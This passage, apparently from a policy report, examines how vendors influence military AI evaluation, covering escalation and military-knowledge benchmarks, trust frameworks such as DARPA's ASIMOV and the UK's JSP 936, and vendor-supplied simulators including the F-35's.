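Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In the other three areas, the differences between models were not statistically significant. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

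The question format changed some results. With only two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the more escalatory models. When Jensen and colleagues added a middle option, such as threatening force, Gemini usually chose that instead. They reported both results, but someone trying to sell Gemini, or to keep it out of a planning tool, could cite just the one that suited them.

They also stressed that these questions have no objectively correct answers. The benchmark can show that one model is more aggressive than another, but not which gives better advice, and it has no pass mark. The questions were only in English and over-represented rich and powerful states. The researchers withheld the full set so that developers could not train on it before the team tested newer models. They published examples and a detailed method, so an outsider could build a similar test but not check this one's results.

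The paper recommends that institutions evaluate models against their own standards before using them and fine-tune them where necessary. This suits Scale's business, since it sells both services, but the advice is sensible and researchers with nothing to sell might also have given it. The results do not consistently favour Scale's customers either. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all on Scale's customer list, yet Meta's smaller Llama model was among the most escalatory, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models were among the least.

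### EdgeRunner's tests of its own model

EdgeRunner AI wrote the tests for its own product. The company sells software that runs language models on laptops and phones without a network connection, which is useful to troops cut off from a data centre. It took an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting model with GPT-5, then one of the leading models.

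The evaluation used four test sets. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without help from AI. For the other three sets, language models generated the questions and answers, and three Army officers checked them. Both models were run on each set at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The table lists a winner wherever the difference was statistically significant.

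| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner's model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The company presented this as "military task parity", but a tie meant only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions and 32% more on the medic questions. Both results counted as ties because the samples were too small to rule out chance. To demonstrate parity, the company would have had to decide in advance how large a gap would matter to a medic, then use enough questions to rule out a gap of that size.

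Making 12 comparisons also raises the chance of a false win. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one false winner at the usual 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A strict correction divides the threshold by 12, to about 0.4%. Only three of the five significant results would remain significant, one for EdgeRunner and two for GPT-5. The correction can also discard real differences, but it shows that the evidence for parity is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

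#### Choices that could have helped EdgeRunner

The automated process that produced EdgeRunner's training data also produced the three test sets that experts did not write from scratch. The company used different prompts for the tests and removed questions that matched or closely resembled the training data. But the tests and training data still shared the same approach to choosing what matters in a manual and phrasing an answer, which EdgeRunner's model had practised and GPT-5 had not. All of EdgeRunner's wins came on these three sets, but so did both of its losses.

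Neither model could look anything up during the military tests. EdgeRunner's product can search documents and cite them, so a soldier using it would often have access to the relevant manual. A closed-book test favours the model that was trained on the manuals.

EdgeRunner had less opportunity to favour itself in the grading. A judge model from another company, Atla, compared each reply with the reference answer, using a standard prompt from software made by the UK AI Security Institute. EdgeRunner published that prompt and an outline of its code. The judge could give credit for partly correct answers, but could still mark down a good reply that differed from the reference.

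EdgeRunner withheld the actual scores and gave only error rates relative to GPT-5's. On general military knowledge at medium effort, its model made about 5% fewer errors. That could mean 38 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 40, or 3.8 instead of 4. A commander might accept the model only if its error rate were the lower of the two, 3.8 in 100.

The company also withholds all but one example question from each set, citing national security. It invites any US service member or civil servant to request an audit of the data and methods. A Pentagon buyer could therefore check the result before relying on it, but academics, journalists and foreign buyers cannot.

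### The Army's own benchmark

The US Army has built a benchmark, MilBench, without a vendor. Its Research and Analysis Center began the work after analysts found that an open model they were using in a large Army experiment struggled with military jargon. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes MilBench and TRACLM, a series of language models that the centre trained on Army publications.

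MilBench has four sets of 10,000 items, adapted from an earlier project by the Army and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In these, a model must fill in a missing word, for example, or judge whether one sentence follows another. A fifth set contains 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and Army officer courses. Officers take these exams too, so their scores offer a comparison that the CSIS and EdgeRunner benchmarks lack. Ruiz and Sell hope eventually to be able to say that a model performs about as well as an average Army captain. A buyer could use that level as a pass mark, though passing an officer's exam does not prove that someone can do an officer's job.

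The Army was not selling TRACLM, but the same team built the model and wrote its test, MilBench. The test draws partly on Army doctrine, which TRACLM was also trained on, so the model had an advantage similar to EdgeRunner's. Ruiz and Sell compared five models, and TRACLM's latest version came first on two of the five Army tasks, the missing-word and next-sentence tests. On the officers' exams it scored 69.9%, behind Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 8B, which scored 72.9%. Unlike EdgeRunner, the Army team published the actual scores, including this unfavourable one.

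MilBench accepts only multiple-choice answers, so it could not test the chatbot that summarises after-action reports. Some of its questions refer to material missing from the dataset, and others contain garbled text, so Ruiz and Sell described the tasks as unfinished. The staff college questions came from online study guides, so a commercial model could have been trained on them.

The rest of the data is closely held, but testing a commercial model over the internet means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Ruiz and Sell warned that this might rule out testing commercial models unless someone could guarantee that no logs would be kept. MilBench may therefore be unusable on the models that the Pentagon now offers through its portal. The department could fix this in its contracts by requiring vendors to delete the logs or to let the Army run the models on servers it controls.

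## Who decides what counts as trustworthy military AI?

A benchmark can measure how often a model is right, but soldiers still have to decide how far to rely on it. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the system. A system is trustworthy if it does its job reliably and lawfully in the conditions where the force will use it. Users have calibrated trust when they rely on the system only as much as its reliability in the situation justifies.

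A vendor can raise trust without improving the product. Suppose operators use a detector to sort vehicles into military and civilian. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. Operators working alone are right 80% of the time in any weather, and half the vehicles appear in fog. If the operators follow the detector on clear days and their own judgement in fog, they are right

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

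of the time. The maker then redesigns the display so that every label comes with a crisp outline and a short explanation. The operators like it so much that they follow the detector in fog too, and are now right only

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

of the time. Their mistakes rise from 125 per 1,000 vehicles to 225, which is more than the 200 they would make with no detector at all.

Operators would report more confidence in a survey, and usage logs would show their reliance doubling, although the detector's trustworthiness has not changed. To catch the problem, a tester has to compare how often operators follow the detector with how often it is right, separately for clear weather and fog.

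Whoever writes a trust framework decides whether anyone has to make that comparison. Companies helped write or apply four prominent frameworks from the United States, Europe and Australia. The UK Ministry of Defence instead issued its own binding rule for its staff.

### Weapons makers and an ethics benchmark

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs ASIMOV, a programme to measure whether autonomous weapons can behave ethically. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven organisations it had hired: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab's American company, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Six are companies, and Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab make weapons. Arizona State University shares the University of New South Wales's contract, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring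 ethical readiness* (2025), and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works with Saab.

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets the terms of the work. Each team breaks the Pentagon's five Responsible AI principles into things a tester can observe, such as whether a weapon complies with a no-strike list, estimates harm to bystanders or can disengage. The team then defines readiness levels for each principle, so a weapon might reach level 5 on "responsible" and level 8 on "equitable". It also builds a simulator to generate many versions of a scenario, for example by moving civilians closer to the target, cutting communications or changing the rules of engagement.

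DARPA set numerical targets for the benchmark, not for any weapon. "Coverage" is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can score, and must reach 80% in the first year and 95% in the second. "Repeatability" is how often the benchmark returns the correct level when small details change, and must rise from 68% to 95%. DARPA's worked example is looser, because it only counts how often similar scenarios receive the same score. By that measure, a benchmark that put every weapon at level 5 in every scenario would be perfectly repeatable. To apply the stricter definition, someone must first decide the correct answer to an ethical question.

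The companies can choose their first scenarios, and they define each level and the scoring method. But a government team that includes military testers can add its own scenarios and evaluates each benchmark against DARPA's targets. A separate group advises on ethics and law, and a panel of outside technical specialists reviews the work.

DARPA's requirements also mean that a future weapon may have to expose its intermediate reasoning through "test ports", not just its final decisions, to be scored. Weapons makers might not have chosen this themselves, because it would be inconvenient for a vendor with a secret model. During the programme, the teams have to try out their benchmarks on open-source or otherwise transparent algorithms, and DARPA does not pay them to develop algorithms.

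Saab describes a scenario generator, guided by a language model, that changes a situation step by step to bring out ethical difficulties. It says this kind of stress also helps autonomous systems learn better behaviour. Training a weapon on the same generator that later tests it would inflate its score, just as EdgeRunner's shared question-writing process could have inflated EdgeRunner's results. I found no sign that Saab plans this, but a buyer should ask whether the same generator is used for both training and testing.

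#### The objection to the choice of teams

A philosopher whose team DARPA had turned down told The New Republic that paying Raytheon (now RTX) to work out the ethics of weapons it would make was "kind of an Onion headline", referring to the satirical newspaper. When asked whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered that "they do anyway".

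The magazine also suggested that DARPA had split the money into small awards because its leaders suspected a dead end, but that inference is weak because DARPA had announced in January 2024 that it expected to make several awards. The sums are modest for the arms industry. DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

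ASIMOV is not binding. DARPA says it is not writing a formal standard, but it designed the work so that later Pentagon programmes could create one. It also argues that numerical standards are critical to wider acceptance of autonomy, which makers of autonomous weapons also want. If a later standard used Lockheed Martin's definition of level 5, the company would have helped set the standard for its own future products. The legal ban on makers setting operational test criteria would probably not prevent this, because ASIMOV is not a test of any particular weapon.

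Outsiders cannot judge whether the definitions favour whoever wrote them. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page listed no results in January 2026, and none of the benchmarks appears to be public. DARPA promised in 2024 that the work would be public, although its terms also said that it expected to make teams seek permission before publishing. If the benchmarks were published, a rival or an academic could check for bias by running one company's scoring on another company's algorithm.

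### Europe's volunteer group

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so European governments have no shared law on what makes such systems trustworthy. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is an attempt to start filling that gap. The agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, held a workshop in September 2023 that attracted more than 200 people and 50 proposals from industry and academia. A volunteer working group then wrote the white paper.

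The group published its members' names and employers, which makes it unusually easy to see who took part.

| Employer | Named authors | Working group members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 28 |
| Universities and research bodies | 2 | 8 |
| Defence ministries and EU bodies | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 42 |

Companies supplied about two-thirds of the working group. Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA each employed two of the authors. EU defence ministries had to approve the text and the agency then cleared it for publication, so the companies' large share of the group doesn't show that they controlled it. Relying on volunteers favours large arms companies, which can spare staff more easily than a small university department or a campaign group can.

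The white paper is, in its own words, "food for thought", and it creates no obligation for governments. The agency expects it to contribute to an updated action plan on AI. Most of the paper's recommendations are for further work: a shared list of AI risks, a standard way to evaluate generative models, a selection of suitable civil standards and a list of test centres. The paper allows for many kinds of evidence, from laboratory metrics to monitoring in service, but its recommendations set no pass mark for any system.

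Some recommendations would suit the companies. One is "incremental qualification", which would let a force approve an updated model in stages, perhaps overnight before a mission. Vendors would get updates into service faster, but this would also help an army whose enemy had just changed tactics. Another is to measure "sovereignty", meaning freedom from dependence on foreign technology, and to create a shared database of sovereign AI tools. European suppliers could gain from that at the expense of American ones, though many European governments want this for their own reasons.

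Other recommendations would place more demands on vendors. The authors call for "product-neutral" evaluations that identify a system's weaknesses as well as its potential, under realistic conditions and against military standards. They also want measures of ethical performance that experts can audit nationally and internationally, and warn against ethics becoming a box-ticking exercise. A group set on protecting its employers from scrutiny would have had little reason to recommend this, although it is much easier to call for an audit than to undergo one.

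### Airbus applies a checklist to its own aircraft

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a European project for a new fighter that will fly with drones and share data with other forces. Airbus, which is engineering part of it, set up a forum with the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE to discuss the legal and ethical questions. The forum has brought in Germany's defence and foreign ministries, academics, campaign groups and the church. That is a wider range of people than the European Defence Agency's working group, but the participants had no power to approve or reject a design.

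A much narrower group of nine Airbus engineers organised themselves to write the forum's technical paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* (Azzano, Boria and colleagues). They tried ALTAI, a voluntary self-assessment checklist for civilian AI that an expert group had drawn up for the European Commission, on the part of FCAS that would detect and identify targets. They used two of its seven chapters, on transparency and accountability.

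They found that about 90% of the questions in those chapters were fully applicable. That figure does not measure how well the aircraft would identify a target, and at such an early stage there was little to measure. But the engineers postponed the chapters on human oversight and technical robustness, which bear most directly on whether the system would pick the wrong vehicle. They recommended that the technical staff responsible for target detection apply the checklist themselves, with the authors helping them interpret the questions.

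Self-assessment is useful during design because engineers can fix problems before an outsider would see them, but it cannot reassure a buyer as an outside test can. Airbus was only partly responsible for the choice of method, because the Commission's experts had designed ALTAI for voluntary use and only one of the 52 experts came from Airbus. Azzano and colleagues also argued for a conservative attitude to autonomy in weapons and for meaningful human control at key points in the design, both of which would limit what the company could sell.

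The paper also shows how an idea can move from a company to a public body. Azzano and colleagues asked whether ALTAI should be adapted for defence. Bruno Carron, one of the nine engineers, was later an author of the European Defence Agency white paper, and another, Alexis De Cacqueray, contributed to it. The white paper praised the work on ALTAI and FCAS and recommended a defence version of the checklist. Carron or De Cacqueray may have proposed this, but ALTAI was well known by then and someone else could easily have done so. The white paper also went further than the engineers by warning that a list of questions is not enough without training from an expert.

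### Athena AI and the Australian method

Australia's framework began with a 2019 workshop attended by more than 100 people from 45 organisations. They included officials, academics, journalists and people from industry, according to Defence Connect's *Findings from review into ethical AI use in Defence released*. The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019) names the sponsors of a conference on the subject that year as the defence department's science group, an air force team and the Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre.

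The resulting report, the Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, sorts the subject into five "facets" covering who is responsible for the AI, how it is controlled, how people can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. The report also provides tools for documenting risks. It is not official policy. When it released the report, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) said the findings would support the "potential development" of policy and doctrine.

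One of the first products associated with the method was Athena AI, made by a small Australian company of the same name. The software looks for people and objects that an attacker must not target, such as civilians, the wounded, surrendering soldiers and buildings with protected symbols. It then alerts the operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built it. Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI. Of the other five authors, one was at a university law school and four worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, which had helped the company design the product's ethical and legal support.

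The case study and the method were not independent. The Athena project started in 2018, and some techniques tried on it in 2019 became tools in the 2021 report. Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz, who co-wrote that report, then co-wrote the case study. So the product helped shape the method, and people involved with both then described how well the method had worked for the product. They disclosed all of this, and there was good reason to develop the method this way, because a method nobody has tried on a real project may be useless. But the overlap means that agreement between the method and the product is weak evidence that either is good.

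Nearly all the evidence in the case study is about process. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of difficult decisions. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks, listing who must deal with each one and when. These steps could well have made the software better, but they do not show how often it fails to recognise that a soldier is surrendering.

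That number matters for calibrated trust. An operator who has seen the software raise many correct alerts may start to treat the absence of an alert as permission to fire. This habit becomes more dangerous the more protected people the software misses. Roberson and colleagues recognised the general problem and called for training on when to cross-check the software. They reported that the team tests each model on footage it has not seen before, but they gave no scores or pass marks. Government scientists were independently evaluating how people perform with the software, but the article did not include their results. Roberson and colleagues also wrote that the reputation Athena AI had built through this process "has led to business growth".

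Government scientists, as well as vendors, produce this kind of evidence. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) applied the same method to a command system that existed only as a concept. The scientists had no product to sell and no finished system to test. A project may lack scores because it is at an early stage, which is a fair excuse for a concept but a weaker one for a product with customers.

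### A rule that binds the ministry

The British approach is much closer to an order. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. It applies to all the ministry's staff at every stage of a system's life, from research to disposal.

JSP 936 has no universal scale of dependability because no single score would suit both a targeting system and a personnel chatbot. Instead, each project must define performance targets for the conditions in which people will use the system, and must show that the system meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A project buying the detector that performs poorly in fog would have to state whether its operating conditions included fog and, if they did, show that the detector met a target in fog.

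Like the Pentagon's manual, the directive requires held-out data, which a separate team uses to verify the model. Higher ethical risks require more senior approval. Individual commands can approve minor and moderate risks, major ones go to a department-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

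The directive also addresses calibrated trust. Training should cover unusual cases that strain the partnership between people and machine, so that users learn when to rely on the system. When AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information, which makes the AI's influence easier to gauge.

Staff can "tailor" the directive's requirements when a system cannot meet them, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and says that many supporting tools are unfinished. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool made with the ministry's science laboratory.

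Putting the directive into practice has been slow. In October 2025, the ministry's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), described this work as at "a formative stage". Each part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who must submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. These officers do not test or certify systems, and in the statements the ministry is largely reporting on itself. Independent AI assurance is hard to find because supply and demand are both limited, according to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also reports practical difficulties in applying the directive.

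The directive affects vendors mainly through their contracts. It requires projects to monitor how a system performs in service, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that this requirement has yet to be written into concrete contract terms. A vendor that has not agreed to share performance data after the sale may have little reason to do so. Vendors can also influence the targets, because the ministry calls compliance a "shared endeavour" with suppliers and a project team may depend on the vendor to say what is achievable.

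### What did the companies change?

If company authors tend to replace performance thresholds with process requirements, or outside checks with self-assessment, the texts with the most company authors should be the least strict. The evidence only partly supports this.

| Text | Who wrote it | Pass mark for a military system | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV benchmarks | Six teams led by companies, one by a university | None published | A government team checks the benchmark | No |
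| European white paper | 10 of 16 authors from companies | None in the recommendations | Left to future work | No |
| Airbus paper on FCAS | All nine authors from Airbus | None published | The system's own engineers | No |
| Athena AI case study | One of six authors from the company | None published | Government scientists, results not reported | No |
| JSP 936 | The ministry | Each project must set its own | A separate verification team and senior officials | Yes, on ministry staff |

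The Airbus paper, written entirely by company staff, relies on self-assessment, while the ministry's own directive is the most demanding of the five. But ASIMOV has numerical targets and a government team to check them, although companies lead six of its seven teams, because DARPA imposed both requirements before it chose the teams. How strict a standard is may therefore depend more on what the customer requires than on who employs the authors.

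The texts also serve different purposes. A ministry can give its staff orders, but a volunteer group can only make suggestions, so a white paper by 16 academics would not have bound anyone either. Isolating the companies' effect would require comparing two groups with the same task and powers, one with vendors and one without.

Drafts would be the next best evidence. The European Defence Agency's version history lists a first draft in October 2024, a version for ministries that December and a final submission in March 2025, but only the finished text is public. If an early draft contained a minimum score that was later removed, the comments on it might show who had objected and why. The Airbus paper is a shortened version of a much longer one meant for the forum's own use. In Britain, an ethics panel that includes people from industry has reviewed draft policy. The ministry had issued JSP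 936 internally by May 2024, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024). The public version came six months later. Without the drafts and comments, outsiders cannot tell whether vendors weakened these texts, strengthened them or made no difference.

Australia is the exception, because Roberson and colleagues reported that techniques from the Athena project went into the national method. A vendor's project therefore had a documented influence on a government-published framework, but this is not evidence of harm, since the techniques may be good. The independent evaluation of Athena AI could help settle that if it compared operators' mistakes with and without the software and its results became public.

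## What happens when the seller also supplies the simulator or the training?

Testers would need many encounters with wounded or surrendering soldiers to compare operators' mistakes with and without software like Athena AI. Nobody can stage those encounters with live weapons, but testers can simulate them. A simulator is a program, sometimes connected to real cockpits or electronics, that imitates a system and its surroundings. Its builder decides how fog looks, how the enemy behaves and how well the sensors work, and sometimes also sells the product under test.

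### Why testers simulate

The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives the usual reasons for using simulation in operational tests. Testers may not have the enemy's real weapons, a battle may be too large or dangerous to stage, or there may not be enough friendly forces available. Live trials are also expensive.

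AI adds a statistical reason, because its failures can be scattered among ordinary cases. If a drone's software makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

No air force will fly 3,000 live trials of one drone, but a computer can simulate that many cheaply. The simulated trials will reveal a mistake only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes it. Congress does not accept simulation alone as the operational test of a major weapon, so the practical question is how much of the evidence can come from a simulator.

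### How a simulator can favour a product

Take the invented detector that finds 95% of targets in clear weather and 60% in fog. Suppose its maker also sells the army a simulator that draws fog as an even grey haze. Real fog is patchy. The maker's engineers have tuned the detector on the even haze for months, so it finds 85% of targets in simulated fog. A rival trained its detector on real footage. That one finds 95% in clear weather and 80% in real fog, but only 70% in the unfamiliar haze. With 40% of targets in clear weather and a pass mark of 85%, the results are:

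| Detector | Score in the simulator | Score in real weather |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator maker's | 89% (pass) | 74% (fail) |
| Rival's | 80% (fail) | 86% (pass) |

The simulator reverses both verdicts, although nobody has cheated. The simulated haze might be the best its engineers could produce. If both firms had tuned their products in the same simulator for the same length of time, both scores might be too high, but the firm that made the simulator would have lost its advantage.

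Assumptions about enemies and sensors can also make a system look better than it is. A drone that practises against a simulated pilot who always breaks left will do well against that pilot, but not necessarily against others. A simulated camera with too little noise can hide software's inability to cope with a dirty lens. Builders do try to get these things right, though each effect they simulate is still a model that somebody had to write. Slides from NAVAIR (2018), the US Navy's aviation command, list weather and smoke effects in both visible light and infrared, and the changing light of sun and moon, among the features of its air combat simulator.

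### How testers check a simulator

The military evaluates a simulator in three steps. Verification checks whether the program does what its designers intended. Validation tests whether its results match the real world closely enough for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator for that purpose, so accreditation for training pilots to land does not cover testing missiles.

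Under the manual, the manager responsible for developing the simulator also plans its verification and validation, but only the operational test agency can accredit it for an operational test. The agency sets the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Under DOT&E guidance, the agency must also make its own assessment, and matching the whole simulated environment to reality matters more than validating every component separately.

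Two of the manual's rules would have caught the problem with the foggy simulator. Testers should collect live data across as much of the range of conditions as possible, so a few days in real fog would have exposed the gap between 85% and 60%. They also must not validate a simulator with the data its builders used to create or adjust it. This rule applies the principle of held-out test data to the simulator instead of the product.

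The rules are weakest where simulation is most useful. If nobody has live data on a new enemy missile, testers have nothing to compare the simulated one with. The manual allows other evidence, such as physical laws, tests of individual parts and expert review, but says that a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation. DOT&E can also waive the requirement to accredit a simulator before the runs that count towards the evaluation. Government testers need the maker's models, data and engineers for all of this, so the manual tells them to secure access in the contract. The F-35 programme shows what can happen without that access.

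### The F-35 and its missing simulator

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. Its operational test needed a simulator because no test range could reproduce the number and variety of modern air defences the jet might face. From 2001, Lockheed had the job of building one, called the Verification Simulator, according to POGO's *The F-35*.

DOT&E warned in 2010 that the simulator was short of money, and the Pentagon added $250 million to the simulator's budget after restructuring the programme. In 2011 the programme office considered having the government build it, but left the work with Lockheed. POGO objects that this ignored a potential conflict of interest, since Lockheed would be supplying the simulator used to judge its own aircraft.

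The main problem, though, was delay. By 2015 the team had collected less than 10% of the planned comparisons with flight data, and in most of those the simulation differed significantly from the real aircraft. DOT&E blamed "inadequate leadership and management" by both the programme office and the contractor. When Lockheed sharply raised its price for finishing the work, the programme office gave the job to NAVAIR, which proposed a government-run replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment.

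#### Eight more years

The independent testers opposed the switch. They had complained about Lockheed's simulator for years, but they thought switching would require the Navy to rebuild too much of it. They also did not believe NAVAIR's promised savings, because the government would still have to pay Lockheed to connect its models of the aircraft to the new system. They predicted that the replacement would not be ready for the operational test, then due to start in August 2017.

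The prediction was correct. The Navy could build the cockpits, the landscape and much of the simulated enemy, but it needed Lockheed's model of the F-35's sensors and of the software that combines their data, known as "F-35 in a box". *F-35 JSF*, DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2016, said negotiations over the model had made "very limited progress" that year and called the planned accreditation date of May 2019 "not credible".

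Pentagon officials attributed the slow start to a disagreement with Lockheed, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 JSE Delay Due To Dispute With Lockheed, DOD Says*. Lockheed replied that it had delivered its products and that the legal dispute was not causing further delay (Carey, 2019, *Dispute Not Stalling F-35 Testing System, Lockheed Martin Says*). The dispute was over nine algorithms in the box, which Lockheed claimed as its own intellectual property. According to Defense Daily, the F-35 programme said that the simulated tests did not need those nine, which makes it harder to attribute the whole delay to the dispute.

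The government team had technical trouble too. In August 2020 it emerged that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35, and testers could not use it until engineers fixed it, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). The programme asked three research institutions whether the simulator was feasible, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Joint Program Office Expects to Receive Analysis on Feasibility*.

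The operational test agencies eventually recommended accreditation, and the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator, "with limitations", on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported 65 remaining deficiencies, some of them in Lockheed's model, but concluded that the testers had worked around them well enough. Pilots then flew 64 simulated trials: 11 defending against aircraft, 22 defending against cruise missiles, and 31 combining attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. They finished on 21 September, according to Military Times (2023). These trials made up 42% of all the mission scenarios in the operational test, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*.

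#### What the delay cost

The last open-air trial ended in June 2021, so the simulator alone delayed the rest of the test by about 27 months. Late software and unmodified test aircraft had caused earlier delays. In 2022 GAO told Congress that the decision on full-rate production was more than ten years late, largely because of the simulator.

The law kept the F-35 in "low-rate" production until the test was over, but the Pentagon still planned to buy up to 152 aircraft a year. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon would own a third of its planned fleet before the full-rate production decision, and would have to pay to modify those aircraft if the test found faults. By the end of September 2023, the US services had 628 F-35s, not counting those used only for developmental tests. The programme reached full-rate production in March 2024.

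The documented harm from this dependence on a seller was delay. Nothing in the record shows that Lockheed stalled to avoid a bad result, or that its model made the aircraft look better than it was.

#### Was public ownership worth it?

The case for the Navy's simulator is stronger now than it was in 2015. The Navy controls the simulated battlefield and can use it for other aircraft. It has flown uncrewed combat aircraft in the simulator alongside F-35 pilots, and new sites are under development at three bases, according to NAVAIR. A company selling a rival drone has more reason to accept a score from the Navy's simulator than from Lockheed's. Researchers at GTRI, Georgia Tech's applied research institute, have helped validate the Navy's simulator, adding another check from outside Lockheed.

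Although the government owned the building and the simulated battlefield, it did not own the simulated aircraft. In April 2024 the government and Lockheed settled their dispute and agreed that the services could put the simulators in their own facilities, according to Overt Defense (2024). The licence still restricts how the government may use, modify or share the nine disputed products. DOT&E also reported that licensing problems had delayed updates to the simulator for newer versions of the aircraft. Each new version needs a new model from Lockheed, so the government cannot bring the simulator up to date until Lockheed delivers one.

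No one can know whether Lockheed would have finished sooner if it had kept the job. It is more useful to compare what happened with a hypothetical 2001 contract that required the company to deliver its models and give the government full rights to them. Lockheed would probably have charged more for such a contract, but it had much less bargaining power before the Pentagon had bought hundreds of aircraft.

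### Applied Intuition sells the test track and the driver

Lockheed owned the best model of an aircraft it had built, whereas Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company founded in 2017, sells simulation as a separate product. Its Axion tools let developers build and test autonomous vehicles in virtual environments. It also sells Acuity, software that controls such vehicles, and has bought EpiSci, a company known for autonomous fighter jets and drones (Applied Intuition's *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space*). The contractor SNC uses Acuity in an air-defence vehicle.

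In May 2026 the CDAO (which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office that November) chose Applied Intuition to build the platform for its Autonomy Factory. The platform will give developers, programme offices and military operators a shared place to "develop, validate and certify" autonomous systems (Applied Intuition, 2026). Applied Intuition cannot certify systems itself, but a programme office could end up comparing the company's Acuity software with a competitor's in a simulator that Applied Intuition made.

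That would raise at least two of the conflicts that procurement lawyers recognise. Applied Intuition's objectivity could suffer if its staff help write the scenarios or adjust the simulator. It could also gain unequal access to information, because a platform that hosts competitors' software may record where that software fails. Even if those records are kept completely secret, the company's own autonomy engineers may know the simulator's quirks better than anyone else, and that is enough to produce the reversed verdicts in the fog example.

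The announcement describes no separation between the company's testing and autonomy businesses, no rule on who may see competitors' results, and no independent check of the simulator against live trials. As with Scale AI, the contract may contain unpublished protections.

There are good reasons to want one shared platform. Applied Intuition argues that vendors waste money by each building the same infrastructure, and that the military is left with no common source of truth. Scores from five vendors' private simulators are indeed hard to compare. Competitors also seem willing to use Applied Intuition's tools. Scientific Systems, which develops autonomy for aircraft and boats, says that Axion helped it get through testing bottlenecks. A company that built both the simulator and the vehicle may also find faults faster, because its engineers see how the two fit together.

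The same arrangement is spreading. In February 2026 the company's British arm won a contract from the defence ministry's science laboratory to lead a consortium building a test bed for drone swarms. That project combines simulation with live flight trials, which should make simulator errors easier to catch. In March the company announced that it had delivered a system for collecting the US Navy's sensor data for AI development. One supplier may therefore provide the data, the simulator and some of the software that the military tests in it.

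### QinetiQ and the British ranges

Britain has had a similar conflict of interest for longer. In 2001 the government split its defence research agency. It kept one part, now the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, to give it impartial advice, and turned the rest into a company, QinetiQ, which it later sold. QinetiQ runs many of the Ministry of Defence's test ranges under a long-term agreement signed in 2003, and also sells equipment such as robots and target drones.

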